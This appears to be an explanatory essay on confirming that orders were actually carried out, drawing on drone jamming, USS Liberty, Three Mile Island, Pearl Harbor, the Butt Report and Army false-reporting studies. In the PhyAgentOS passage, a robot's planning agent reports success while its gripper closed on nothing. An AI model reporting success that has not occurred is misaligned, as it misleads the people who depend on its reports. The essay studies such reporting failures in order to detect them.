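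*Drone Wars*, from The Reset, a newsletter by the British politician Tom Tugendhat, reports that about 30 percent of Ukrainian drones get through Russian defences. It attributes this to jamming, but the figure does not separate jamming from other defences. Schwennesen, in *Eyewitness to war*, finds that interference with control links has not disabled Ukraine's small-drone fleet, because its makers have adapted. He describes the video link as more vulnerable than the control link for both sides. Losing video also makes confirmation harder, because the pilot relies on it to see what the drone is doing.

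Any such rate can go out of date quickly. A Ukrainian officer quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* said that when Russian engineers change a type of drone, his unit can overnight lose the ability to bring it down. According to the article, some drones that lose their link fly on and others return to the last place where they had a stable signal. Some Russian drones can steer themselves to a target that the pilot has already selected, so a sender who loses contact with one cannot assume that the attack has failed.

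The Russian and Ukrainian armies have both responded to jamming by replacing the radio link with a cable. According to Forces News, a fibre-optic drone unwinds a glass thread as it flies, which carries commands to the drone and sends video and telemetry back to the pilot. Jammers can't block these signals because they don't travel by radio. Russian fibre-optic drones first appeared in large numbers in August 2024, against Ukrainian troops in the Kursk region, according to the Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*. Their typical range was 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026, and later reports put it at 40 to 50, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*.

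Molloy reports that the cable's spool reduces the load a drone can carry and that the fibre snags on trees. In wooded parts of Kursk, pilots had to fly slowly, and soldiers shot the drones down with shotguns. The price of good fibre has risen from about $4 to nearly $30 a kilometre, according to UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement*, citing the Financial Times. Some manufacturers have chosen wireless control or satellite terminals instead.

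It is hard to tell how far fibre has replaced radio overall. In Ukraine's National Guard, 70 percent of the drones in use are now fibre-optic, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%*). But another 2026 article in The Kyiv Independent describes Ukraine as far less reliant on cable-controlled drones than Russia. Both may be right, because the National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces.

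### Recipients that do not answer

Some recipients stay silent on purpose. Seawater blocks most radio waves, and the very low frequencies that reach a submerged submarine need transmitting antennas far too large for it to carry. To reply by ordinary radio, the submarine has to raise a mast or release a buoy, which may reveal its position. A ship or battalion under radio silence can still listen, but it keeps its transmitters off so that the enemy cannot locate them. In both cases the sender expects no reply, whether or not the order arrived.

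The sender can number its messages in sequence and repeat each one on a schedule. A submarine that receives messages 14 and 16 then has evidence that it missed 15, and can wait for the next repeat. The sender does not learn of the gap. Commanders can also set a default before departure, such as leaving the patrol area on a given date unless the submarine receives other orders. This relies on the exception that Aspnes notes, since an outcome fixed in advance requires no messages, but the submarine may then follow an outdated plan.

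A tool that broadcasts orders to a submarine should return the time of the broadcast, not a confirmation of delivery. The first evidence that the order arrived may be the submarine's movement, or a report weeks later.

### The orders to USS Liberty

In June 1967, US commanders tried to move USS Liberty, a Navy ship that collected intelligence from radio signals, away from the war between Israel and Egypt. Their orders had to pass through several relay stations before going out on a fleet broadcast, a transmission that ships monitor. A House of Representatives subcommittee traced five messages in a 1971 report, reprinted in NSA's *Remember the Liberty*. All times here are Greenwich Mean Time.

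| Message | Order | What happened to the ship's copy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 June, 22:30, Joint Chiefs of Staff to European Command | Keep the ship 20 nautical miles from Egypt and 15 from Israel | Went to the Philippines by mistake and reached the broadcast at 21:35 on 8 June |
| 8 June, 01:10, Joint Chiefs to European Command | Cancel the earlier order and keep the ship at least 100 miles away | Went to the Philippines by mistake, then to the National Security Agency in Maryland, where staff filed it |
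| 8 June, 04:55, Naval Forces Europe to Sixth Fleet | Carry out the 100-mile order | Nobody sent the ship a copy |
| 8 June, 06:25, European Command to Naval Forces Europe | Carry out the 100-mile order | One copy disappeared at a relay station in Germany, and another reached the broadcast at 16:46 |
| 8 June, 09:17, Sixth Fleet to Liberty | Carry out the 100-mile order | Went to Greece by mistake and reached the broadcast at 15:25 |

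Israeli aircraft attacked the ship at 12:10 on 8 June, and torpedo boats followed at 12:35. The attacks killed 34 men. The subcommittee counted 75 wounded, but *Attack on the USS Liberty* (Stroh, 2009) gives 171 injured.

The first message shows that a gateway can accept a message without forwarding it promptly. The Army's communications station at the Pentagon received it at 22:41 and did not send it to European Command until 12:55 the next day, more than 14 hours later. By then the Joint Chiefs had long since cancelled the order, but the message had no effective expiry time, so it still went out on the broadcast that evening.

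The Sixth Fleet, which controlled the ship, acknowledged the 100-mile order by teletype at 04:45, more than seven hours before the attack. A modern tool that tracked the order only as far as this acknowledgement would have produced a genuine receipt marked "accepted". But the fleet commander did not release his own order to the ship until 09:17, and he sent it through the normal message system although a voice circuit was available. The order waited over an hour on his flagship behind one message marked Flash, the highest precedence, and seven marked Immediate, the next highest.

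*Attack on a Sigint Collector, the U.S.S. Liberty* (Gerhard and Millington, 1981) cites a congressional staff study of about 452 high-precedence messages from the crisis. Only 22 percent of the Flash messages and 30 percent of the Immediate ones met the official criteria for their markings. Senders had used Immediate for matters such as press conferences and staff reassignments.

Naval officers told the same investigators that Liberty's captain would have moved "within minutes" if he had received even an information copy. They were answering a hypothetical question after the event, but the claim is plausible. However, the ship's orders allowed it to come as close as 12.5 miles to Egypt. From there it would have needed several hours to reach the 100-mile line, so an order that arrived at noon would have been too late.

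According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Attack on USS Liberty (AGTR-5)*, the ship did receive one related message just before the attack. The message instructed the crew to act on the Joint Chiefs' 100-mile order, which they had never received.

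## Actuators and munitions that do not do what they were told

A command can arrive intact and on time and still fail in the actuator, the part of a machine that does the physical work, such as a valve, a gripper or a bomb rack. In one of the best-known civilian cases, on 28 March 1979, a valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stayed open after the control system had signalled it to close. A lamp on the control panel led the operators to believe for more than two hours that the valve was shut.

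### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

The reactor heated water under high pressure, which kept the water from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer maintained the pressure, and a relief valve on top of it opened if the pressure rose too far. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) reconstructed the first minutes almost second by second. Shortly after 4:00 a.m., the pumps that fed the steam generators stopped. The reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded, and the relief valve opened as designed. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had dropped far enough for the valve to close, and the power that had opened it went off, but the valve stuck open.

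The lamp told the operators only that the power was off. Their reasoning from there went roughly like this:

1. The power that opens the valve is off. This was true.
2. Without power, the valve closes. This was how the valve was supposed to work, but it had already stuck open once, a year earlier.
3. The valve is therefore shut, and no water is escaping through it. This was false.
4. The drain pipe below the valve is hot only because steam passed through it earlier. This was false too, but it followed naturally from step 3.
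5. The water level in the pressurizer is rising, so the reactor has plenty of water. In fact the level rose because the water was expanding and, later, because steam in the reactor was pushing water into the pressurizer.

Within five minutes, the operators had cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. By 6:48 a.m., as much as two-thirds of the reactor core may have been above the water. The inquiry estimated that the metal casing had failed on about 90 percent of the fuel rods. It concluded that the accident would have remained a minor inconvenience if the operators had realised the valve was open and closed the backup valve behind it.

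The plant added the lamp after the valve stuck open the first time. The President's Commission found that the lamp showed only that the valve had been signaled to close, not whether the valve had closed.

The operators also had better evidence. Under one emergency procedure, a drain pipe temperature of 200°F meant an open valve, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F. But this valve or another had been leaking slightly for some time, and the shift supervisor, who remembered normal readings of about 198°F, attributed the higher figure to leftover heat. Another clear sign of a leak was a 4:11 a.m. alarm for high water in the building's sump, but it came amid more than 100 other alarms, and the printer that logged them fell more than an hour and a half behind.

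At about 6:00 a.m., a representative of the reactor's manufacturer asked by telephone whether the backup valve was shut. The operators closed it at 6:22. It is unclear whether his question prompted them, because one operator testified that they closed it when they could think of nothing else to try.

A similar valve had stuck open in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant, which was running at only 9 percent power. Operators closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. According to the President's Commission, the manufacturer and the regulator both investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do.

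### Command, position and the state of the object

The lamp measured the command signal. Two other measurements were possible, and each can differ from the one before it.

| Machine | Command signal | Actuator's position | State of the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief valve | The power is off | The valve is open or shut | The reactor keeps or loses its water |
| Robot gripper | The software has sent "close" | The fingers have moved together | The cup is in the gripper or still on the table |
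| Bomb rack | The aircraft has sent "release" | The hooks are open or shut | The bomb has left the aircraft or is still hanging there |

A position sensor on the valve, like those in circuit breakers, would have stopped the operators' reasoning at step 2. The sensor can also fail, or someone can falsify its reading, but it measures the valve's actual position, which the command does not determine.

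Another fault at Three Mile Island the same morning shows why a correct reading of a valve's position may not be enough. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator saw that the emergency pumps for the steam generators were running, but a closed valve on each of the two pipes stopped the water from reaching the generators. Two lights on the panel correctly showed that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one light, and the inquiry could not establish why the operator missed the other. Eight minutes passed before anyone opened the valves, though the delay did not significantly affect the outcome.

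For a strike, the last column of the table depends on whose task it is. The object of the rack's task is the bomb, but the commander's is the radar, and several more things have to work after the bomb is released for the strike to affect the radar.

### A gripper that closes on nothing

The same problem occurs when AI systems control robots. *PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) begins with a robot that tries to pick up a cup but closes its gripper on empty air. The motion controller records that the arm followed its path within tolerance, and the planning agent reports that every tool call returned without error. If a runtime signed these replies, the receipt would be valid even though the cup was still on the table.

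PhyAgentOS is software that connects AI planners to robots and distinguishes between a run ending and a task succeeding. The planner first writes down the goal and the criteria for accepting the result. After the run, a component called the SessionVerifier compares these with observations from before and after the run, a log of the actions and any relevant history. It then returns a verdict of success, failure or replan.

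The earlier observation is necessary because the goal is often to change something, and a picture of an open drawer doesn't show that the robot opened it. The check can also correct a mistaken report of failure, for example when the robot's grasp fails but it knocks the object into the right place. The verifier may be a fixed rule, an AI model that interprets images, or both, and it can also be wrong.

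Liu and colleagues tested the system on three sets of simulated tasks without retraining the models that controlled the robots. If a model's first attempt failed, the verifier could diagnose the problem and let the model continue from where it had stopped.

| Simulated tasks | Models tested | Success at first attempt | Success after verifier and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, tabletop tasks | 4 | 74.5 to 97.3 percent | 75.5 to 98.6 percent |
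| CALVIN, all five steps of a chain | 3 | 38.9 to 85.3 percent | 45.6 to 89.4 percent |
| RoboCasa365, kitchen tasks, 250 runs per model | 3 | 17.6 to 35.6 percent | 26.8 to 42.8 percent |

Every model improved, but the experiment doesn't test the case of the missing cup. The verifier ran only after an attempt had counted as a failure, so the results don't show how often it would catch a false report of success. Some of the improvement may also come just from having a second chance. The trials on real robots focused on safety functions, such as blocking commands that exceed speed limits, and did not produce large-scale figures for completed tasks.

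### Release, guidance, fuzing and detonation

A bomb has to leave the aircraft properly and steer to the right point, its fuze has to trigger the explosive at the right moment, and the explosive has to detonate. In June 2025, US B-2 bombers dropped twelve 30,000-pound GBU-57 bombs on Fordow, Iran's underground uranium enrichment plant. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reported on these stages separately at a briefing four days later. According to DefenseScoop (2025), he said that the bombs had been "built, tested and loaded properly", and that they had left the aircraft at the planned speed, steered to their aim points and exploded.

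The fuze settings mattered because the plant lay deep inside a mountain. Caine explains in the briefing, transcribed in CNN's *Interview with Sen. Tim Kaine (D-VA)* (2025), that each bomb had its own impact angle, final heading and fuze setting, and that a longer delay lets a bomb penetrate further before it explodes. A bomb with too short a delay could therefore hit the right shaft and explode with full force, but too high to damage the machinery below.

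NewsNation's *What we've learned about military aspects of US strikes on Iran* describes a planned sequence of six bombs. The first was to blast the cap off a ventilation shaft, the next four were to go down it, and the sixth was a spare in case an earlier aircraft or bomb failed.

Caine's evidence that the bombs exploded came from sources other than the bombs themselves. He attributed it to intelligence, without giving details. Pilots of following aircraft also saw the first bombs explode, according to the U.S. Army's *'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site*. There was no video from inside the plant, and Caine left it to the intelligence agencies to assess the damage.

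### Reliability in tests and hit rates under jamming

Excalibur is a US artillery shell that steers by GPS. By October 2010, US howitzer units had fired 115 of them in Operation Enduring Freedom, the campaign centred on Afghanistan, with 87 percent reliability, according to *Excalibur*, a report from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E). A later version had an estimated reliability of 97 percent in its operational test, where the requirement was 90 percent, according to DOT&E.

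A dud is a munition that arrives but does not explode. These reliability figures differ from dud rates because they can also count other faults, such as fins that fail to open. If the 87 percent covers every kind of fault, about 15 of the 115 shells failed in some way, and at most about 15 were duds.

Excalibur shells lost most of their accuracy in Ukraine within months. Ukrainian reports covered nearly 3,000 of them fired between December 2022 and August 2023. The hit rate fell from 55 percent in January 2023 to 6 percent in August, according to the Kyiv Post, citing The New York Times. The reports attributed the decline to Russian jamming of GPS signals. Such jamming does not stop the gun from firing or the explosive from working, so most of the shells may well have exploded in the wrong place. A record of shells fired, or even of explosions, would have shown little change.

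The 6 percent figure is less certain than it looks. According to a Washington Post article reprinted in the Sun Journal, the assessment relied on people seeing where shells landed, but crews fired far fewer in the later months and many of those went unobserved. Suppose, for illustration, that a unit fires 100 shells, observers see 40 land, and 6 of those hit. The hit rate is 6 percent if the unit counts every unseen shell as a miss, and 15 percent if it leaves them out. Accuracy probably still fell sharply, especially since Ukrainian crews abandoned the shell.

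The same article gives figures from Ukraine's confidential assessments for other weapons:

| Weapon | Accuracy in Ukraine | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| JDAM, a guided bomb dropped by aircraft | Within weeks of its introduction in February 2023, bombs missed by 65 feet to about three-quarters of a mile | Improved guidance arrived in May 2023. Hit rates reached a low in July but were above 60 percent for much of the year |
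| GBU-39, a smaller guided bomb dropped by aircraft | Nearly 90 percent hit, after deliveries began in November 2023 | Ukraine still considered it resistant to jamming in spring 2024 |
| GLSDB, a version of the GBU-39 launched from the ground | Ineffective, with no hit rate given | US engineers were working on changes in spring 2024 |

*Jamming JDAM*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, reports that leaked US documents also suggested jamming was affecting JDAMs. The GBU-39 and the ground-launched GLSDB performed differently, so a hit rate for one version of a weapon may not hold for another. Jamming was only one cause of the GLSDB's trouble. If the Pentagon's acquisition chief was talking about this weapon, as outside experts believed, it also had tactical and logistical problems.

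Small errors can matter as much as large ones. A Ukrainian official said that a rocket that lands 10 metres from a floating bridge falls in the water. One battalion commander, watching a strike in the fog near Bakhmut through a separate reconnaissance drone, saw every rocket miss.

Both sides have adapted since the first failures. The US stopped supplying Excalibur in late 2023, and two Ukrainian artillery commanders confirmed that their forces no longer used it, according to The Japan Times (2024). The Ukrainian assessments end in April 2024. Officials then expected the weapons that still worked to lose effectiveness within a year, so none of these percentages is a safe estimate for 2026.

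### What a weapon can report before it is destroyed

A weapon usually destroys its own transmitter when it works, so what it can report depends on the stage of its use and on whether it has a transmitter at all.

| Event | How it can fail | What the aircraft or weapon can report | What that report leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | The bomb stays on the rack or leaves at the wrong speed or angle | The aircraft can sense that the bomb has gone | Where the bomb will land |
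| Guidance | The bomb steers to the wrong place | The bomb can send its own estimate of its position during the fall | Whether the estimate is right |
| Fuzing | The fuze does not arm, or triggers too early or too late | The fuze can report that it has armed | Whether it will trigger at the right moment |
| Detonation | The explosive does not go off, or only part of it does | Nothing after a full explosion | Whether the explosion happened |

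The guidance report is the easiest to trust too much. A GPS-guided bomb steers by its own estimate of its position. If jamming makes that estimate wrong, the bomb can send data showing a perfect approach while it falls several hundred metres from the target. Only an outside measurement, such as radar tracking or an observer's report of the impact, would reveal the error.

A fuze could in principle send a last message as it triggers, but the message would show only that the fuze had triggered, not that the main charge had exploded. A bomb like those used at Fordow would also have to transmit the message through the mountain above it.

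Some weapons send video until just before impact, which shows what they were about to hit but not the damage. After that, the only evidence is normally the loss of signal. If the signal stops at the expected moment of impact, the weapon may have exploded as intended, but it may also have broken apart on landing without exploding, been intercepted just above the target, or lost its radio link behind a hill. The signal can give better evidence of some failures than of success, because a weapon that keeps transmitting well after the expected impact has probably not exploded.

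## Orders carried out by people

Unlike a bomb, a battalion can tell headquarters what it did. But its account comes from the people who had to obey the order, and they may have misunderstood it, misjudged their own work or preferred not to admit a failure. The agent's receipt is usually issued before the battalion has acted or reported back. If the battalion was ordered to occupy a river crossing by dawn, the receipt records only that the order was "delivered".

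### From the inbox to the commander

Some message systems also report when a recipient opens a message. This shows only that a program at the other end displayed the text or marked it as read. A clerk may have clicked on it while clearing the night's messages, so the report does not show whether the battalion commander knows about it.

A receipt that the recipient signs is stronger evidence. In *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*, Alshammari and Bahsi (2026) propose a way to preserve evidence about messages between agents in different organisations. Their software accepts a claim of receipt only if the receiver has explicitly signed one, and does not infer receipt from a network acknowledgement, a web server's status code or a log entry. They say that even a signed receipt does not establish that anyone carried out the request. It may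 not even show that anyone read the message, because a program holding a battalion's key could sign every incoming message without the watch officer seeing it.

An order can also go through a liaison officer, whom one headquarters posts to another to pass on and explain messages. ibiblio's *Critical Period*, part of the report of the Army Pearl Harbor Board, which took evidence in 1944, describes how a US Navy liaison officer delivered a warning of war with Japan to the Army's headquarters in Hawaii in November 1941. He gave it to the operations staff of the commander, General Walter Short. The Navy had sent another warning three days earlier, but Short could say only that he thought he had seen it.

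Someone who understands an order may still wait before acting on it. In the USS Liberty case, the Joint Chiefs of Staff telephoned the duty officer at US Naval Forces Europe to have the ship kept 100 miles from the coast. Staff there prepared an order to the Sixth Fleet but held it until the Joint Chiefs' formal message arrived, according to a Department of Defense account. The Joint Chiefs released that message more than an hour after the call.

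### Roger, wilco and have complied

Armed forces have separate words for some of these stages. On military voice radio, "roger" means the listener has received the last transmission satisfactorily. It doesn't mean "yes". "Wilco", short for "will comply", means the listener has received the message, understands it and will carry it out. Under allied radio procedure only the addressee may say "wilco", so a radio operator who takes down an order for an absent commander should answer "roger".

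A sender who needs more certainty can ask for a read-back, in which the listener repeats the whole message exactly as received. This catches a misheard time or map reference, but a listener can repeat "occupy the crossing" perfectly while thinking of the wrong bridge. The US Army therefore also uses a confirmation brief, in which subordinates explain the task and its purpose in their own words immediately after receiving the order. Later, in a backbrief, they explain how they intend to carry out the task.

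The US military's Variable Message Format, a standard for short digital messages between units' computers, lets a sender request an acknowledgement from the receiving machine, an acknowledgement from its operator, or a reply about compliance.

| Reply | What it means for the order to occupy the crossing |
|---|---|
| Machine receipt | The battalion's computer has received the message |
| CANTPRO (cannot process) | The computer has received the message but cannot use it |
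| OPRACK (operator acknowledge) | A person at the terminal has acknowledged it |
| WILCO (will comply) | The battalion says it will occupy the crossing |
| HAVCO (have complied) | The battalion says it has occupied the crossing |
| CANTCO (cannot comply) | The battalion says it cannot do so |

HAVCO and WILCO avoid the ambiguity of MAVLink's code 0. A recipient replies HAVCO to report having carried out an order, and WILCO only to promise to do so. A tool that sends orders for an agent should therefore return the exact code, the time of the reply and the post of whoever replied.

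HAVCO still depends on what the sender counts as compliance. A battalion that holds only the near bank of the river may honestly report that it has occupied the crossing, when the commander who gave the order wanted both banks held.

### General Short's reply before Pearl Harbor

On 27 November 1941, ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the War Department in Washington sent message No. 472 to General Short. It went out in the name of General George Marshall, the Army's Chief of Staff, but he was away at manoeuvres and several people had drafted it. The Army Pearl Harbor Board thought this might explain its "confusing and conflicting tenor".

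The message warned that negotiations with Japan appeared to be over and that hostile action was possible at any moment. If war could not be avoided, Washington wanted Japan to commit the first overt act, but Short was not to let this endanger his defence. He was to carry out whatever reconnaissance and other measures he thought necessary, without alarming civilians or disclosing intent, and to report what he had done.

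Short had three levels of alert. No. 1 guarded against sabotage, and the other two prepared for an attack from outside. He ordered No. 1 within an hour of receiving Washington's message. He replied, "Report Department alerted to prevent sabotage. Liaison with Navy", and cited the message's number.

This acknowledgement was better than most. Short replied promptly, identified the order by number and named an action instead of merely confirming receipt. He also accurately told Washington that he had prepared for sabotage and not for an air raid.

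Three offices in Washington marked Short's reply as noted. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and General Leonard Gerow, who headed the War Plans Division, both initialled it. Marshall's office stamped it, but Marshall did not initial it. He had initialled a reply from General Douglas MacArthur in the Philippines, which was filed in front of Short's, and he later said he did not remember Short's. The Board found no record that anyone had objected to what Short was doing.

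Gerow accepted full blame for this in testimony after the war, according to Time. He said he had taken Short's message for an answer to something else. The confusion likely came from a separate warning that Army intelligence sent to Hawaii the same day, in which Miles (1941) called acts of sabotage and espionage "probable". Short received that warning only after he had chosen his alert and sent his reply, but a reader in Washington who did not look up No. 472 could easily have thought he was answering it.

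Officials in Washington could also have compared Short's reply with other commanders' replies. The War Department had sent similar messages to the Philippines, Panama and the West Coast, and all three commanders reported stronger measures than Short did.

Short misread Washington's silence. He testified that when he reported his action and received no comment, he was "a hundred percent convinced that they agreed with it". According to the Department of Defense's *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995), military leaders in Washington seem to have assumed that their warning would make the Hawaii commanders more vigilant, and they did not look closely at what those commanders were doing.

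The reconnaissance order got lost in the same exchange. Short believed that long-distance reconnaissance was the Navy's job under an agreement Marshall had approved, and that whoever wrote the message had forgotten this. He did not say so in his reply because he thought reporting his alert was a sufficient answer. The Board replied that the agreement was not yet in effect, and that Short could have used his own reconnaissance aircraft and run his radar around the clock. A confirmation brief would probably have exposed the disagreement, because Short would have had to explain who would search the sea.

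Short's aircraft were parked wing to wing on the airstrips when the attack began, according to Time's *Pearl Harbor Report*. This made them easier to guard against saboteurs but also easier to destroy from the air.

Some later judgements are kinder to Short. ibiblio's *The Question of Sabotage* rejects the view that his reply was "utter nonsense", because officials in Washington, and apparently in Honolulu, expected Japan to move south towards places such as Malaya and the Dutch East Indies. The Board blamed Short but also called Washington's message inadequate. On the more generous reading, Short acted in good faith on an unclear order, did something other than what its senders intended, and reported to them what he had done.

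The Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack (1946) stated as a general rule that issuing an order "entails the duty of inspection" to see that subordinates carry it out properly. In this case, a first inspection would have required only reading Short's reply carefully.

### The Butt Report

Short's report of his own action was true, but British bomber crews in 1941 often misreported theirs, probably without knowing it. They flew at night over blacked-out country, and after each raid the Royal Air Force recorded whether they had attacked their target.

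David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet Secretariat, compared these claims with 633 photographs taken during night bombing, mostly from June and July 1941. If a photograph shows recognisable ground, an analyst can locate it on a map without relying on the crew's navigation. Butt checked whether each aircraft had come within five miles of the target, a generous standard because a circle of that radius covers about 79 square miles.

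| Aircraft recorded as attacking their target | Share that came within five miles |
|---|---|
| All | 1 in 3 |
| Over French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Over Germany as a whole | 1 in 4 |
| Over the Ruhr, an industrial region of Germany | 1 in 10 |
| At full moon | 2 in 5 |
| At new moon | 1 in 15 |

Of every 100 aircraft reported to have attacked the Ruhr, about ten had been near their targets. Crews' claims were most reliable when they could see a coastline or had moonlight, which fits honest error better than lying. The results shocked many readers when they began to circulate in August, though perhaps not the airmen who knew how hard it was to find a target at night.

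The figures leave out crews who reported that they had not attacked their target, so they do not give the success rate of all the aircraft sent. They also cover only aircraft that brought back a usable photograph, and these may not have been typical. A photograph shows where the aircraft was, but a five-mile measure is too coarse to show whether its bombs hit anything.

Better equipment did not remove the problem immediately. In 1942 crews began to use Gee, a radio navigation aid. According to a history published by the Government of Canada, even an accurate Gee fix placed a crew only within a rough diamond three to four miles long and up to half a mile wide. The same history mentions a pilot who, after a raid that April, claimed only that his "bombs dropped over Germany". He claimed no more than he knew, but his report was of little use to anyone planning the next raid.

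### False compliance reports in the US Army

People sometimes submit reports they know are false. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015), a US Army War College study, describes officers who routinely confirmed that they had met requirements when they had not. Wong and Gerras, both retired Army officers, spoke with "scores" of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders, and with some civilians on the Army's staff in the Pentagon.

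A 2002 study found that Army company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. No company could do it all, so any report of full compliance was false. In 2012 the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations and found none where companies could complete all the mandatory tasks in their pre-deployment training cycle.

The officers explained how units reported compliance anyway. One captain said a nine-man squad would have its smartest member take an online course nine times to produce a certificate for each man. Another had reported for months that 90 percent of his vehicles were ready, although he knew they would break down if anyone ordered them to move. Deadlines sometimes made accurate reports impossible. A brigade's report was due on Friday, so the battalions wanted the companies' figures on Wednesday, and the companies had to describe events that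 had not happened yet.

Similar things happened in war zones. A colonel recalled an order to inspect 150 polling sites in Iraq and fill in an elaborate spreadsheet. He said nobody could possibly have done it and added, "We gave them what they wanted." Another colonel said a newly arrived American unit would rate its partner forces poorly, then raise the rating before going home.

Many recipients knew the data were unreliable. Staff officers in the Pentagon said so, and one admitted he used to submit inaccurate data. A false report can therefore persist even when neither the sender nor the recipient believes it, because both need a completed form.

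Wong and Gerras also argue that people find it easier to lie when more steps separate them from the lie. An officer who would never falsely tell a superior face to face that training had taken place might still tick a box saying so. Their other example is signing digitally instead of by hand. They did not test the claim, but it is a reason for caution about using more electronic signatures to address doubts about honesty.

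The study cannot show how common false reports are. Its participants were not a random sample, it gives no rate for any type of report, and readers cannot check the anonymous stories. It is also more than ten years old. However, officers had little reason to invent stories that embarrassed them, and many at first denied ever reporting anything false.

The findings also should not be applied equally to every order. Some officers said they reported quickly and accurately when they understood the purpose, for example after contact with the enemy or when a casualty needed evacuation. But a senior officer said some units did not report enemy contact at all, because each report required a "storyboard", a set of slides that they considered useless. The claim that combat reports are accurate thus comes partly from the officers themselves, and other evidence in the study contradicts it.

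An AI agent can ask for one more confirmation with almost no effort, but the unit has to find time to answer. If agents send hundreds of these requests, they may recreate the conditions that Wong and Gerras describe.

### Ways to check a unit's account

Headquarters can look for evidence that does not depend on the unit's own report. The best source is an observer whose errors and incentives are independent of those of the people who carried out the order. Butt's photographs came close to this, because the camera was not subject to the navigator's errors. The table applies four possible checks to the battalion at the river.

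| Check | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Position tracking | The battalion's vehicles are at the crossing | Soldiers who have left the vehicles, and whether the unit controls the far bank |
| Imagery from a drone or satellite | Vehicles, trenches and a usable bridge at one moment | Troops under trees or in buildings, anything hidden by cloud, and events before or after the picture |
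| A second observer, such as a liaison officer or neighbouring unit | Whether the defence looks real, and what the soldiers say about it | Anything out of sight, and faults that the observer has reason to overlook |
| Records of fuel and ammunition used | The battalion has probably driven or fired about as much as it reports | Where it drove, what it fired at and whether this achieved anything |

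Position tracking is automatic and continuous, but it records only the tracker's location, so a vehicle that a driver has left at the bridge looks the same as one with a crew ready to fight. Jamming or a false navigation signal can also put the vehicle in the wrong place on the map. If the battalion takes its reported position from the same receiver, the two positions will match even when both are wrong.

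Consumption records have a different weakness, in that the unit often writes them itself. A battalion that invents a patrol can also invent its fuel use. A supply depot's record of fuel issued is harder for the battalion to alter, but it does not show how the battalion used the fuel. Signatures for supplies raise separate problems, which come up with convoys.

Headquarters can check a sample of reports rather than every one. Wong and Gerras suggest sampling or auditing as an alternative to asking officers to vouch for minor matters. Suppose one report in ten is false and inspectors, who always recognise a false one, check 20 at random. The chance that they find at least one false report is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. If only one report in 100 is false, the chance falls to about 18 percent. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover that a type of report is generally unreliable, but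 it gives little assurance about one particular order, so someone should inspect the crossing itself if it matters a great deal.

### The case for trusting commanders

A commander on the spot knows things that a tracker or camera cannot record. Suppose the battalion finds the bridge destroyed and occupies a ford two kilometres upstream. The map at headquarters shows that it has not reached its objective, but the commander may have achieved the order's purpose. Or the vehicles may be in the right place, but the commander knows that the soldiers are too exhausted to hold it for an hour.

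The US Army builds this kind of judgement into its doctrine of mission command, under which a superior explains the purpose of an operation and leaves subordinates considerable freedom to decide how to achieve it. Marshall took a similar view at the congressional inquiry, saying he expected a senior officer to carry out a command, according to Papers Past's *Pearl Harbour Attacks*. Officers who expect headquarters to question every deviation may follow a bad plan exactly, or deviate and hide it.

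Checking also has direct drawbacks. Using a drone to watch a friendly battalion diverts it from watching the enemy, and every position report by radio gives the enemy a signal to locate. Reports take time, too. One captain told Wong and Gerras that he sometimes had only four hours between missions, and asked whether he should spend 15 minutes of that time on a storyboard or on planning the next operation.

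These are good arguments for letting commanders choose their methods and for asking them for fewer reports, but weaker ones for accepting a report of the result without question. Bomber crews were closer to the event than anyone in London and still did not know where they were, and officers in the Wong and Gerras study admitted reporting things they knew were untrue. A superior who trusts a subordinate also still has to read what the subordinate writes, which Washington failed to do with Short's reply.

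For the river crossing, headquarters could ask the battalion commander to report once, at dawn and in the commander's own words, what ground the battalion holds and what it cannot do. A single drone flight or a liaison officer's visit could then check the part of the report that the next operation depends on. This would take less of the battalion's time than hourly confirmations, and the commander would still be free to use the ford.

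## Convoys and supply deliveries

A supply delivery is easier to check than a battalion's control of a river crossing, because someone at the destination can count the supplies. Suppose the twelve trucks in the convoy example are each supposed to carry 200 artillery shells to the brigade, 2,400 in all. The shells are all still in the depot when the logistics system returns "movement order created" and the runtime signs the receipt.

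### From the movement order to usable shells

| Event | What should happen | How it can go wrong without anyone noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Loading | The depot crew put 2,400 shells of the right type on the trucks | The crew leave one truck half empty, and a clerk copies the quantity from the order |
| Departure | Twelve trucks leave | One breaks down at the gate and stays behind |
| Checkpoints | Guards or readers log each truck at known points | A truck turns off the road between two checkpoints |
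| Arrival | The trucks reach the brigade's supply point | They reach another unit's supply point, or wait outside the gate |
| Unloading | Soldiers take the shells off the trucks | They unload some, and the rest leave with the driver |
| Count | A soldier establishes how many shells there are and of what type | The soldier copies the figures from the shipping document |
| Acceptance | The brigade takes responsibility for the shells | An officer signs before anyone has opened a box |

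Even an accurate count does not fully establish the effect, which is that the brigade has shells it can fire. Large artillery shells usually need separate fuzes and propellant charges, so a brigade that receives all 2,400 shells it ordered but has no fuzes cannot fire them.

The events can also be far apart in time. Officials told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) that a convoy of contractors' trucks in Kandahar sat in a waiting area for weeks because nobody had told the unit expecting the cargo that the trucks had arrived. Their account appears in *Warfighter Support*, GAO's 2011 audit of supply to Afghanistan. A tracking system that logged only the arrival would have recorded a successful delivery.

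### What each tracking instrument measures

| Instrument | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
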